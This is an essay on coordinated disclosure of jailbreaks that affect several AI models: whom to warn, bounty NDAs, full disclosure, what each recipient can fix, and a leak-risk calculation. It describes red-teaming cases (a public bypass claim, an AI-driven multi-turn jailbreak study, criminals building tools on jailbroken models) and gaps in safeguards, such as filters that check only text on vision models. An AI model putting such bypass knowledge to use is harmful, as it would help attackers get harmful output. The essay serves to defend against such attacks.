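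CERT/CC once identified more than 23,000 Android apps that handled encrypted connections badly and coordinated with thousands of vendors. The seventeen letters in the invented example look manageable by comparison. But CERT/CC also cites a 2016 study by Stock, Pellegrino and Rossow on warning website operators in bulk, which found that identifying whom to contact remained the main challenge. CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* includes flaws that affect unknown downstream vendors among its standard problems.

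When there are too many recipients to keep a secret, FIRST suggests that the finder or a vendor publish a short notice as a partial solution. The notice names the affected products, the worst possible effect and where a full advisory will appear, without hinting at how the flaw works. The team behind OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, did something similar on April 28, 2016, when it announced that a new version due on May 3 would fix several serious flaws. This gave companies that used the library five days to prepare.

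A finder could do the same for an open-weight model by announcing a publication date and inviting hosts to ask for details. Hosts could assign staff and decide whether to add a classifier, and people with private copies would at least see the announcement. Unlike OpenSSL's users, who could expect a finished fix at the end of the five days, the hosts might get nothing to install. The announcement would also tell attackers that a jailbreak exists, although they can usually assume that already.

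Hosts could also add themselves to the list. The tagging scheme described in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* comes from Longpre and colleagues' *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). It assumes that AI failures may transfer between models and that several parties may be able to help. Subscribers could follow a type of harm as well as a particular model, so a government agency might receive every report tagged as affecting cybersecurity. The finder in the example would then not need to work out who hosts the fourth model. The people running the system would need to vet subscribers, because attackers would have as much reason as hosts to sign up.

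### Contracts that settle the list in advance

A finder who signs the non-disclosure agreement (NDA) for OpenAI's or Anthropic's paid programme for weapons-related jailbreaks can lose the freedom to choose whom to tell, even before discovering anything. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 has quite different terms.

| Programme | Who can take part | Top reward | Can the finder tell other developers? |
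|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's bio bounty | accepted applicants | $50,000 | unclear under the NDA |
| Anthropic's jailbreak bounty | accepted applicants | $35,000 | unclear without Anthropic's express consent |
| Anthropic's cyber jailbreak programme | anyone | none | yes |

The figure for Anthropic's jailbreak bounty comes from *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) placed all prompts, model answers, findings and communications under an NDA. In July, OpenAI doubled the top reward from $25,000 to $50,000 and made the programme permanent, but still required participants to sign an NDA (*OpenAI Bio Bug Bounty*, 2026). According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic's jailbreak bounty forbids participants to disclose even resolved jailbreaks outside the programme without Anthropic's consent.

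Suppose the finder in the invented example had signed OpenAI's agreement before finding the prompt. The prompt and the results on OpenAI's model would then be confidential. The results on the other four models might not be, if the finder tested them separately, but sending those developers the prompt would reveal confidential information. A cautious finder would ask OpenAI for permission and warn no other company until it answered.

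OpenAI might well agree, or warn the others itself. But FIRST lists wanting to keep a competitive advantage as one reason vendors fail to share information about flaws. A finder who can't contact anyone else has no easy way to check whether OpenAI warned the others.

Anthropic's other policies show how terms written for software can be awkward to apply to jailbreaks. In its older disclosure policy, Anthropic (2026) asked anyone who found a vulnerability in several AI services to report it separately to each organisation. The current bug bounty rules no longer include this request. In those rules and in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Anthropic promises never to restrict reports of similar flaws in other organisations' services. But in the bug bounty rules it also asks finders not to tell any third party about a flaw in its own systems without its written permission.

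These two rules fit together well enough for ordinary software. A researcher can tell another company about its badly configured server without revealing that Anthropic has one too. With a cross-model jailbreak, the same prompt exposes the weakness in both companies' models, so it is hard to report one without disclosing the other. The cyber programme's explicit permission avoids the problem. Finders can also publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic.

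Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains the difference better than the level of risk does. Anthropic opened the cyber programme after the US government intervened over Fable 5, when the company had a strong incentive to show that it could handle reports properly. It has not offered similar terms for biological or chemical jailbreaks. Finders are currently least free to share the reports that pay the most.

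Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that dangerous jailbreaks need some secrecy. They would keep the NDAs but add exceptions that let finders notify governments and send a jailbreak to every developer whose models it affects. This seems a sensible compromise, because another developer's safety team can use the information to protect its own model and is much less likely than the general public to misuse it.

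Their other proposals would make those reports more useful. Developers would accept jailbreaks all year and across many kinds of harm, instead of opening a programme for a month or two to test one product. They would also publish their criteria for judging severity, and ideally finders could appeal to an independent expert. A developer would need its leadership's approval to overrule the expert, and the decision would count in published statistics. These measures matter more when a finder warns many companies, because companies that use different criteria may give the same jailbreak very different priority.

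In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a central clearinghouse to notify all affected labs and the relevant government bodies at the same time. Simultaneous notice would stop finders or coordinators from favouring particular companies, and X would not have started late in the CERT/CC case. However, it lacks the extra secrecy that staged notice offers early in the embargo. The proposal also concerns labs, so it could still leave out the twelve hosts, even though some of them could add a classifier sooner than the developer could release a new model.

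Until the contracts change, a finder who thinks a jailbreak may affect several companies should make sure that joining a bounty programme won't stop them from warning all of those companies. The finder could get written permission to contact other developers, or report to those developers first and apply afterwards. Reporting first could cost the finder up to $50,000 if the company running the programme then refuses to pay for a jailbreak that its competitors already know about.

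## The case against private advance notice

The finder in the invented example could also send no letters. Short and long notification lists both assume that some company should learn about a jailbreak before the public does, and not everyone in security accepts that. Some think secrecy mostly spares companies embarrassment. Others consider their jailbreak too familiar to be worth reporting, or expect attackers to find it during the embargo anyway. These arguments are independent and lead to different decisions about what to publish.

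### Full disclosure

Full disclosure means publishing the details of a flaw as early as possible. Locksmiths were already debating in the nineteenth century whether to keep the weaknesses of locks secret within the trade. Bruce Schneier, a security writer and cryptographer, gave the best-known modern defence of full disclosure in a 2007 essay, *Damned Good Idea*. Schneier recalls that software companies used to ignore private reports and dismiss flaws announced without details as theoretical. They started fixing flaws once researchers published full details. An insecure product mainly hurts its users, so its maker has little reason to spend money on a flaw until publication makes it a public relations problem.

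AI companies' conduct gives this argument some support. xAI answered a report about chemical weapons with an automated message, and Google runs no disclosure programme for jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that developers also have a reason to play down a successful jailbreak, because they like to advertise that their models withstand outside testing. Many finders who dislike the companies' non-disclosure agreements post their results on X instead.

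Even so, Barton-Cooper and Gleave advise against posting a powerful jailbreak. Attackers could use it to collect dangerous information before the developer blocks it, and no later fix can take back instructions that a model has already given. Publishing a jailbreak also helps potential victims less than publishing an ordinary software flaw does. Someone who reads that a server program is vulnerable can disconnect the server, but someone who might receive a phishing email written by a jailbroken chatbot can't do anything comparable. A business that builds on the model could still add a filter or change supplier.

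The developer of a closed model can protect all of its users at once, so they don't need publicity to prompt them to install a patch. The older argument for publicity still holds for open-weight models, because only a public announcement can reach people with private copies.

The remaining argument is about pressure, and a publication deadline supplies most of that pressure without the immediate harm. Following a practice that Google pioneered, many software researchers tell the company first and publish after 90 or 120 days, whether or not a fix is ready. They cut this to seven days if attackers are already using the flaw. In his essay, Schneier approves of giving companies a head start, provided that full disclosure remains the threat. He objects mainly to secrecy with no end date, which a private report with a fixed publication date avoids. The secrecy terms of Anthropic's jailbreak bounty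 come close to what he objects to, because they cover even resolved jailbreaks.

### Pliny and Fable 5

Soon after Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous researcher known for jailbreaking AI models, publicly claimed to have "liberated" the model by getting around its safety layer, according to SecurityWeek. Anthropic disputed the claim. When a finder announces a jailbreak first, outsiders often have to decide whether to believe the finder, who has a reputation to build, or the company, which has a product to sell. A coordinator could have tested the jailbreak before the announcement.

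It is also hard to say what publicity achieved in this case. Fable 5 went offline within days of its launch. The bug bounty firm 0DIN says in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines We Already Had 11* that one researcher's bypass helped take the model away from every customer worldwide, and treats this as proof that a single published jailbreak can make governments act. The Miami Herald instead traced the shutdown to Amazon's report to the Commerce Department, and Anthropic's new classifier targeted Amazon's technique. If the Herald is right, a private report to a government put far more pressure on Anthropic than a public post did.

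### When the finder thinks there is nothing new

Some people who find jailbreaks warn nobody because they think they have nothing to report. In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) used one AI model to attack three others: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. The attacking model made five harmful requests of each, in separate conversations of up to ten turns. Four of the fifteen conversations ended in a jailbreak, two with Claude and one with each of the others. The models produced two fake academic abstracts, a phishing email and a script for flooding a website with traffic.

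Owiredu-Ashley, an independent researcher, warned none of the three developers before publishing. The successful attacks presented harmful requests as legitimate work. Earlier papers had already described this approach, so Owiredu-Ashley thought the study had found no new technical flaw.

This decision was defensible for these results. The harms were modest, and each model received each request in only one conversation, so the developers would have received weak evidence of a weakness they certainly knew about. A safety team that had to investigate every familiar trick would have less time for serious reports.

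The reasoning is less convincing as a general rule. Owiredu-Ashley withheld the exact prompts because they could help attackers more than the general descriptions already in print. But wording that helps attackers would probably also help developers test their safeguards, and sending it to them would have taken three emails.

A company may not know about a technique that breaks its model, even if the technique has long been in the research literature. The many universal jailbreaks that Barton-Cooper and Gleave report combine simple, publicly available techniques. A developer may have trained its model to resist each technique separately without testing them in combination.

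Anthropic's response to Amazon's report on Fable 5 shows that a company can block a jailbreak even if it isn't novel. Anthropic's statement at the time, which Willison quotes, said the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The flaws it found were minor and already known. Anthropic still trained a classifier to block the technique. But it had an unusual incentive because the government had restricted its best models, and other companies might well ignore a report like this.

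A finder deciding whether to report a prompt would do better to consider whether it works reliably on the current model and how much harm it allows, neither of which depends on who thought of the idea first.

### Whether AI makes embargoes pointless

An embargo assumes that attackers won't find the flaw before the embargo ends. In April and May 2026, open-source developers argued on a public security mailing list about whether this was still realistic. Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for the cloud software OpenStack, started the thread, *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*. Researchers using AI were sending in many reports, and Stanley was tempted to assume that anyone else could easily find the same flaws.

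Jacob Bachmeyer agreed, arguing that an AI model that finds a bug for an honest researcher can also find it for a criminal, so developers should treat such bugs as "already publicly known". Clemens Lang, who works on cryptography at Red Hat, had direct evidence, because several independent groups using AI had reported the same flaw to the company while it was still under embargo. Willy Tarreau had gone further and was already releasing many fixes immediately, leaving unneeded details out of the public description. He thought determination mattered more than having the best model, since an attacker could run a small one several times. By May 20, maintainers of the Linux kernel and of three widely used DNS servers seemed to have reached similar conclusions, according to Alan Coopersmith of Oracle.

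In a follow-up message, Stanley explained that OpenStack allowed embargoes of up to 90 days, but that handling so many reports in private was causing more accidental leaks. Overworked developers were pasting secret reports into public AI services to get help with fixes. Making a report public would let many more people work on it.

Other participants weren't persuaded. Peter Gutmann had found that Claude gave partly different answers to the same question at different times, which makes an exact repeat less certain. Colleagues told Stanley that AI companies took about six months to work new data into their models, longer than any OpenStack embargo, and that searching with AI was still slow and expensive. A participant posting as ROI AI objected most sharply. They had reported a dozen flaws to OpenStack without hearing that any was a duplicate, and OpenStack had made one of the serious ones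 public. ROI AI called this negligent and said they would not have reported the flaw if they had known. Publishing immediately can therefore discourage people from reporting flaws to a project.

Bachmeyer replied that developers are lucky if the second person to find a flaw reports it. If that person is a criminal, attacks begin while the developers are still keeping the flaw secret. Stanley's compromise was to avoid embargoes unless they were necessary.

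Lang's evidence is the strongest in the debate, but he gave no figures, and ROI AI's experience suggests the opposite. Both can be right, because many people scan popular code for obvious bugs, while only one person may find an obscure flaw.

It is less clear how far any of this applies to jailbreaks. They have become easier to find. CNAS credits a search method published in February 2026 with opening "a new era of easier jailbreak discovery", and the UK AI Security Institute needed only hours to find universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *Policy Pulse*. But two researchers who attack the same model may find quite different prompts, while two who scan the same source code are looking at the same bug. 0DIN says it already had eleven working jailbreaks for Fable 5 when another one made the news. It sells this kind of testing, so it has an interest in reporting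 a high count, but the number is consistent with what Barton-Cooper and Gleave report about other models.

If a model has dozens of working jailbreaks, the chance that someone finds the same one during a three-week embargo may be fairly low, but they are much more likely to find another that works as well. Skilled attackers therefore lose little when a finder keeps one prompt secret. The embargo mainly holds back people who would use a jailbreak but wouldn't look for one themselves. Tarreau's argument about determined attackers doesn't cover these people, because using a published prompt takes no determination.

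The risk of rediscovery is therefore a good reason to keep an embargo short, but a weak reason to skip private notice. A developer needs the warning more urgently if an attacker might find the same flaw within a few days. The 2023 transfer study and Anthropic's many-shot paper also expected others to find their techniques, and companies received warnings about both before publication.

### Withholding the technique from companies and the public

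A finder who distrusts companies doesn't have to publish the jailbreak. Owiredu-Ashley shared the prompts only with researchers who asked for them, and offered summaries of two especially sensitive test requests only to verified AI safety researchers. This policy gives no company advance notice, but it also withholds the prompts from the public, so it needs a different defence than full disclosure does.

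The policy's main advantage is that attackers don't get a working prompt. Independent experts can also check the finder's claim, which would have helped in the dispute over Pliny's claim. However, the policy gives up both benefits of the other approaches. The developer can't build a fix from details it hasn't seen, and it faces little public pressure over a jailbreak that outsiders can't examine. The experts are also a notification list themselves, and any of them could leak the prompt.

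Keeping a technique completely secret from the companies is difficult in practice. Testing a prompt on a closed model sends it to the developer's servers, where it may be logged, though the company may not notice it without a report. Owiredu-Ashley's secrecy was also incomplete because the study released the AI model that had generated the attacks, which anyone with enough computing power could use to produce new ones.

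Experts help most when they pass on what they learn. Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk* summarises OpenAI's account of the tests before GPT-5.6's launch, in which the UK institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round. These kept working through long tasks such as finding software flaws and writing exploits. OpenAI says it reproduced the specific attacks reported to it and added defences against them before release. The institute kept finding new jailbreaks, so the model was hardly secure, but users never had access to a version open to the attacks already reported. If the institute had shared its results only with other experts, OpenAI would have launched the model without those defences.

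### When the technique is already public or in use

The case against private notice is strongest once attackers have the jailbreak. In July 2026, Mascellino reported in *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* that a Russian-speaking hacker known as Trim had built a commercial hacking tool on jailbroken Claude models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking so that chatbots will help them fix weapons, design explosives and plan attacks. If a group like this already has a technique, a long embargo keeps it from businesses and smaller providers that could defend against it, while the attackers keep using it.

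How much the finder should publish depends on how far the technique has spread. A prompt on a popular public forum is no longer secret, so the finder can discuss it openly at once. If only one criminal group has it, posting the full prompt would give it to everyone else. In that case the finder could warn the affected developers immediately and publish within about a week, as software researchers do for flaws that attackers are already exploiting.

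Developers may not know about a prompt that breaks their models even if it is on a public forum, and Anthropic accepts reports of some jailbreaks found there. A finder who sees no point in an embargo can still send the prompt to all five developers on the day of publication, when it is no longer a secret that any of them could leak.

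## What each recipient can do with a warning

The value of advance notice depends on what the recipient can change. A lab that runs its own model has several possible fixes, but a site that only distributes model files has very few.

### Closed frontier labs

A closed lab has the most options because nobody outside the company and its cloud partners holds a copy of the model. Its quickest option is often to tighten a classifier it already runs. Anthropic sets Fable 5's classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and it can widen this safety margin. Doing so might stop a new jailbreak within days, but it would also block more requests from honest users. It therefore works best as a stopgap while the lab trains a classifier on the technique. Anthropic took a little over two weeks to do that after Amazon's report.

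Some design choices make a hasty fix less disruptive for users. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, Anthropic sends it to Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, so the user usually still gets an answer. The lab can also loosen a classifier once it knows more. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes changes that made one classifier block far fewer harmless biology questions than it did at launch.

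A warning also lets a lab check whether anyone has already used the jailbreak. Anthropic analyses past use of its models for patterns of misuse, and a lab with the exact prompt could search its records for earlier examples. It might discover that attackers had the technique before the finder did, which the finder has no other way to learn. That would be a good reason to shorten the embargo.

Further training can make the model itself more resistant. This takes longer, because the lab has to check that the new training hasn't damaged anything else, and the improvement may have to wait for the next release.

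To respond well to a warning, the lab needs the full prompt, the model versions it works on and how often it succeeds. A few reworded versions of the prompt would help the lab avoid building a defence that catches only the original wording. The finder can usually black out the most dangerous parts of the model's answers.

### Small API providers

The thirty-person provider in the invented example has no classifier to tighten and nobody to train one, but it could rent or download one. Microsoft sells one such filter, Azure AI Content Safety, which screens for harmful content and attempted jailbreaks. According to the documentation for agentgateway, a program that can check traffic to and from AI models, the filter works with any language model, including those on other companies' clouds or a provider's own machines.

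Cloudflare and OpenAI also offer ready-made filters. Cloudflare's *Block unsafe prompts targeting your LLM endpoints with Firewall for AI* describes a service that checks prompts before they reach a customer's model. The service is built on Llama Guard 3, a classifier that Meta lets anyone download. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* presents downloadable models that check content against a written policy. The operator supplies the policy, so a small provider could presumably respond to a warning by adding a few sentences to it, without training anything.

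A ready-made filter can help a great deal against familiar attacks. In *Azure Guardrails for DeepSeek-R1*, the security vendor PointGuard AI reports that 37.6% of jailbreak attempts on the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 succeeded without Microsoft's filters and 5.0% succeeded with them. The company considered the filters effective against basic jailbreaks but found that they made almost no difference in some other categories. An attacker who can keep trying new prompts would eventually get past a filter that misses one in twenty.

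The prompt in the example has already got past the classifiers of two frontier labs, so a general-purpose filter may well miss it too. The finder could also warn the filter's supplier. Microsoft and Cloudflare can update a rented filter for all their customers, so one report to either could protect many small companies that the finder would struggle to contact. A new version of Llama Guard would spread more slowly, since everyone who runs a copy would have to install it.

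The provider needs little information to act on a warning. The finder can name the vulnerable model, describe the kind of harm and recommend a filter. Once the filter is running, the finder can try the prompt again and report whether it still works. The provider needs the prompt only if it wants to train its own defence. If no filter works, the provider can withdraw the model or replace it with a better-protected one.

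Setting up a rented filter might take a few days, and checking that it doesn't block ordinary customers could take a few weeks. Whether a warning arrives in time depends partly on the kind of company. Among the 264 companies in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025), 8% of model providers offered no way to report a vulnerability, compared with 68% of companies selling data science and machine learning platforms.

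### Open-weight developers

An open-weight developer loses control of a copy once someone has downloaded it. The files contain the whole model, and a program on the user's machine can run it without contacting the developer. The developer therefore can't switch the copy off, change its behaviour or find out that it exists. Earlier downloads keep working even if the developer deletes the original files or changes the licence.

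Withdrawing a model can even encourage people to copy it. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image-generation models, announced a ban on models depicting real people after pressure from payment processors. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how users organised on Discord to download the models and upload them to another site. If a developer announced that it was withdrawing a language model because of a jailbreak, people who wanted the vulnerable version would know which files to save.

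Some users remove the safeguards altogether, and anyone who runs the altered models has little need for a jailbreak. *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, a study of 8,608 model repositories on Hugging Face, found a growing number of open-weight models that people had altered to get around their safety training.

In a 2026 test of one cross-model jailbreak on 23 models from seven providers, several open-weight models complied with nearly every harmful request, while Anthropic's recent closed models complied with none. A downloaded model doesn't come with the classifiers that a closed lab runs around its own models, and the person who downloads it decides whether to add any.

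Warning open-weight developers can still do some good. Many of them also run their models as a service, and there they have the same options as a closed lab. They can publish a classifier, as Meta and OpenAI have done, and send it to the larger hosts before the jailbreak becomes public. They can also put a notice on the model's page for anyone running a private copy. Some of these users, such as a university that offers a chatbot to its students, will want to fix the problem.

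A warning may help most with the next release, because the developer can train the new model to resist the technique and test it before anyone outside has a copy. Any weakness that remains at release will stay in the released files permanently. A finder who knows a new version is due in two weeks should therefore warn the developer immediately, even if hosts and other recipients can wait. The developer needs the full prompt and enough examples to train against.

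Protecting the developer's own service might take a few weeks, and a more resistant release would probably take months.

### Clouds that run other developers' models

Cloud companies can filter the open-weight models they run, but their own documents show that they differ considerably in how much they filter by default.

Microsoft applies filters to nearly all the models it offers through the classic version of Foundry, its cloud service for AI models, whoever developed them. For text models, the filters check requests and answers for hateful, sexual, violent and self-harm content, and check requests for jailbreaks. None of the categories covers cyberattacks, so a request for malware might get through unless the jailbreak check caught it. For two of Meta's Llama vision models, the filters check only text, so a jailbreak could hide part of its request in an image.

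According to Microsoft's *Guardrails & controls for Models sold by Azure (classic)*, customers can also switch off the content filter for an individual deployment, and some ways of connecting to a model bypass it unless the customer adds it separately. A warning to Microsoft could therefore improve the default filter for many customers without protecting all of them.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) relies more on monitoring for abuse. It tells customers of Bedrock, its service for running AI models, that refusals come partly from each developer's safety training and vary between models. *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes automated checks for breaches of AWS's rules and the developers' rules. AWS can ask a customer it suspects of abuse for an explanation and suspend the account.

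AWS keeps nearly all requests to Fable 5 and the model's answers for up to 30 days to look for abuse, though some large customers are exempt until the end of 2026. It does not share these records with Anthropic, the model's developer. Anthropic could search its own records for a newly reported jailbreak, but only AWS could search those on Bedrock. This is a good reason to tell a cloud company about a jailbreak of a closed model, even though the developer will build the fix. For OpenAI's closed models, AWS keeps only traffic that a classifier has flagged. This rule does not cover OpenAI's open-weight models, so AWS would probably have little to search if the jailbreak affected one of them.

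Fireworks AI, a smaller company that hosts open models, leaves safeguards to its customers. It applies none by default but suggests options such as Llama Guard (Fireworks AI, *Model security*). A report to Fireworks AI would help mainly if the company passed the warning on to those customers.

The reporting channels are just as uneven. Microsoft investigates harmful AI answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons that contain information not readily available to the public. It also accepts reports of answers that make harmful or illegal activities much easier. It gives these reports no severity rating and concentrates on finished services, such as Copilot, so it may give less attention to a jailbreak of an open-weight model on Foundry.

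Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* tells finders to submit jailbreak reports through the company's security portal under the heading "AI derived harm". These reports usually earn no reward. The program also tells finders to report flaws in OpenAI's models directly to OpenAI, so a finder who jailbreaks Copilot should write to both companies.

AWS promises a reply from a person within 24 hours of receiving a vulnerability report. If the flaw is in another company's product, AWS will notify that company and coordinate between it and the finder. That coordination could be very useful for open-weight models. However, the July 2025 policy doesn't mention jailbreaks, so a finder should ask whether it covers them before sending a prompt. AWS also asks finders to publish nothing until it has dealt with the flaw, which conflicts with a fixed publication date. According to CyberScoop, Amazon's bug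 bounty covers jailbreaks, but only for selected researchers testing Amazon's own Nova models.

Fireworks AI directs customers who have problems with safeguards to a Discord server, an account representative or a general enquiries address. The Discord server and the general address are poor places to send a secret prompt.

A cloud company that runs its own filter needs the full prompt to test the filter, and might then need a few days to a few weeks. A company that leaves filtering to its customers needs only the name of the vulnerable model, the kind of harm and the planned publication date.

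### Sites that distribute model files

Hugging Face, the best-known site for sharing AI models, can remove files and suspend accounts. But removing a popular model because one prompt gets past its safeguards would mostly inconvenience honest users, and anyone who already had a copy would keep it. A notice on the model's page would be more proportionate, especially if it linked to a suitable filter.

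Hugging Face has more control over Spaces, the part of its site where people use AI apps in a web browser, but recent complaints about sexual deepfakes show how little moderation there was. In July 2026 Senator Margaret Hassan, ranking member of the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), wrote to the company about a review of nearly 500 Spaces by the watchdog AI Forensics. Only 3% showed signs of checking the app's output, and none checked users' requests. Hugging Face had reportedly said it was not technically possible to filter prompts or scan answers across the whole platform.

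AI Forensics built a prototype that automatically tests whether an app on Hugging Face Spaces can produce sexual deepfakes. It concluded in an August update to *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) that this kind of detection was feasible. That could be true even if filtering every request is not feasible, since testing each app occasionally is much easier. Hugging Face could use a similar tool to find apps vulnerable to a known jailbreak, but it would need the prompt.

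Hugging Face accepts reports on its site and by email, and it does respond to some specific ones. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* recounts that Hugging Face removed some, but not all, of the models the publication sent it links to in July 2025. A finder should likewise send links to the affected models and apps. The site could post a notice within days without being given the jailbreak prompt.

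### The recipients compared

The times in this table are rough estimates, and they assume that the right person reads the report promptly.

| Recipient | What it can do | Likely time | Least it must be told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed frontier lab | tighten or train a classifier; search past use; train the next model | days for a stopgap, weeks for a classifier, months for a new model | full prompt, affected versions, success rate |
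| Small API provider | rent or install a filter; withdraw the model | days to weeks | affected model, kind of harm, whether the prompt still works |
| Filter supplier | update the filter for its customers | weeks | full prompt and some variations |
| Open-weight developer | protect its own service; publish a classifier or notice; train the next release | weeks for its service, months for a release | full prompt and examples for training |
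| Cloud that runs others' models | add or update a filter; search stored traffic; suspend accounts; warn customers | days to weeks | full prompt if it runs a filter or searches traffic; otherwise model, harm and publication date |
| Site that distributes files | post a notice; remove files or apps | days | links to affected models, publication date |

### When attackers can switch models

How much harm each of these fixes prevents depends on which other capable models are still vulnerable. An attacker usually needs only one, so if a jailbreak stops working on one service, they can switch to another.

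Suppose 600 people want to use a jailbreak to write phishing emails, 100 on each of six equally good models. Five developers block the jailbreak and the sixth does not. If nine in ten of the 500 blocked attackers switch to the sixth model, 450 join the 100 already there, and 550 people still get their emails. The five fixes have stopped only 50 people, and a sixth would stop the other 550.

The result depends heavily on how many attackers switch. If only half switched, the same five fixes would stop 250 people. Some attackers would give up because they don't know which other models are vulnerable, don't want to open another account or can't afford the hardware to run a model themselves. Someone who copied a prompt from a forum out of curiosity is more likely to give up than a criminal who makes money from the jailbreak.

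The last fix is worth a lot, but getting it requires every recipient to succeed, so its value alone doesn't justify warning as many recipients as possible. If each of six developers independently has an 80% chance of blocking the jailbreak before publication, the chance that all six succeed is only about 26%. If one of the six models has open weights, the chance of closing every route is practically zero, because private copies will remain vulnerable whatever the developer does.

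For ordinary phishing, then, a finder who warns everyone can expect to make misuse less convenient but probably can't stop serious criminals.

Switching between models matters much less when the harm falls on a service's own users. A teenager who gets instructions for self-harm from a jailbroken companion app probably hasn't compared other models first. Each fix then protects a different group, so the benefits roughly add up. A small provider with a few thousand vulnerable users could deserve an early warning even if its model wouldn't interest a criminal.

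### When only the strongest models can help

Anthropic's safeguards take into account that people can switch to other models. The company aims to stop Fable 5 from finding software flaws that other widely available models cannot find. If many of those models could find a flaw, Anthropic would rather let Fable 5 find it too, so that defenders can fix it.

A finder can compare each vulnerable model with the best model an attacker can already use without a jailbreak, which may be an open-weight model with its safeguards removed. If the vulnerable model gives no better help with the harmful task, warning its developer will do little to prevent that kind of misuse. If it gives much better help, its developer should be among the first the finder warns.

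The list of developers to warn can therefore be much shorter when a jailbreak unlocks help that only the strongest models can give. Suppose that only the two frontier models in the invented example can guide someone through a difficult cyberattack. Both are closed, so two fixes could cut off that help entirely. If each developer again has an 80% chance of succeeding, the chance that both succeed is 64%, and the finder can focus on helping those two companies.

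The finder may have difficulty telling which models belong in this group, because a jailbroken model may produce long, confident instructions that don't work, and judging them often takes an expert. The first lab to receive the report could try the same task on other companies' models, as Anthropic did after Amazon's report. The finder could then add to the list any developer whose model performed as well.

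A lab that tests other models has a stake in the result, because a jailbreak of its own model looks less serious if other models can do the same thing. The finder should ask which models the lab tried and ask to see their outputs.

More models also become able to help with a difficult task over time. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* cites researchers who say open-weight models are closing the AI capability gap between China and the United States. Once an open-weight model can help with a task, fixing the closed models will prevent much less harm. A finder therefore can't safely reuse last year's list, even for the same kind of jailbreak.

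### Ranking the recipients in the invented example

If only the two frontier models can give the dangerous help, the finder should send both labs the full prompt on the first day. Soon afterwards, the finder should warn any cloud company that sells those models and keeps records of their use, so that the company can search for earlier misuse. The finder can warn the other three developers and the twelve hosts later, unless tests show that another model is just as capable.

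If all five models can help, for example with phishing, a sensible order would be:

1. The two frontier labs. They already run classifiers and accept jailbreak reports, so they are the most likely to turn a full report into a quick fix.
2. The Chinese lab, judging only by what it can technically do. It runs its model on its own servers and can therefore protect everyone who uses its service.
3. The open-weight developer. It can't repair existing copies, but it can prepare a classifier for the hosts and improve the next release. If that release is only days away, the developer should move to the top.
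4. Those of the twelve hosts that run their own filters, along with the companies that supply filters to the others. They can use the full prompt and may protect many smaller businesses.
5. The thirty-person API provider. The finder can tell it early that its model is vulnerable and recommend a filter, but should keep the prompt back until the provider has somewhere safe to receive it and a way to use it.
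6. The remaining hosts and any site that distributes the files. A notice a few days before publication would give them time to warn customers and choose a filter.

The order of warnings should change if the main danger is to the model's users rather than to other people. Suppose the small provider's model powers a companion app for teenagers and the jailbreak produces encouragement to self-harm. The finder should then warn the provider at the same time as the frontier labs and offer to help it test a filter, because a fix at another company would not protect those users.

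## How a longer list raises the risk of a leak

If the finder in the invented example sends the full prompt to all seventeen recipients, any of them could leak it. An employee might post it online, a thief might copy it from a poorly secured inbox, or an engineer might paste it into a public chatbot while working on a fix. Basic probability shows how quickly these risks add up and when a recipient's fix is worth the added risk.

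### The chance of at least one leak

Let p_i be the chance that recipient i leaks the prompt before publication. This covers the recipient's staff, its contractors and anyone who breaks into its systems. Assume for now that recipients leak independently, so a leak by one makes a leak by another neither more nor less likely. Recipient i keeps the secret with probability 1 − p_i. Multiplying these numbers together gives the chance that everyone keeps it, so the chance of at least one leak is

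1 − ∏(1 − p_i)

where ∏ means "multiply together for every recipient". The percentages below are illustrations, not measurements.

| Who gets the prompt | Chance of at least one leak |
|---|---|
| six recipients at 1% each | about 6% |
| thirty recipients at 1% each | about 26% |
| six at 1% each and twenty-four at 3% each | about 55% |

Adding twenty-four careful recipients raises the risk of a leak by 20 percentage points. If those twenty-four are less careful, the risk rises by another 29 points, so how careful the recipients are matters at least as much as how many there are. Longer lists often include less careful recipients, because a finder tends to start with companies that have security teams and reporting channels.

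In the invented example, suppose the two frontier labs each have a 1% chance of leaking and the other fifteen recipients each have a 3% chance. Telling only the labs carries a 2% risk of a leak. Sending the prompt to all seventeen raises the risk to about 38%.

### When to add another recipient

Let L be the extra harm that a leak would cause, and let S be the chance that the prompt would stay secret until publication without the new recipient. For that to happen, nobody already on the list can leak it and no outsider can find it independently. If the new recipient leaks with probability p, the chance of keeping the secret falls from S to S(1 − p), a drop of p·S. The expected cost of adding the recipient is therefore p·S·L, and the finder should add it only if

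harm averted by its fix > p·S·L

Suppose a leak would do 100 units of harm, and six recipients, each with a 1% chance of leaking, already have the prompt. The chance that none of them leaks it, S, is about 0.94. Adding a seventh recipient with a 3% chance of leaking adds 0.03 × 0.94 × 100, or about 2.8 units, of expected harm. The seventh recipient belongs on the list if early notice lets it prevent more harm than that.

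The formula includes S because a leak does no extra damage once the secret is out. After thirty recipients have the prompt and S has fallen to 0.45, telling the same newcomer adds only about 1.4 units of expected damage. If there is also an even chance that someone else finds the jailbreak during the embargo, S halves, and so does the expected damage from telling each recipient.

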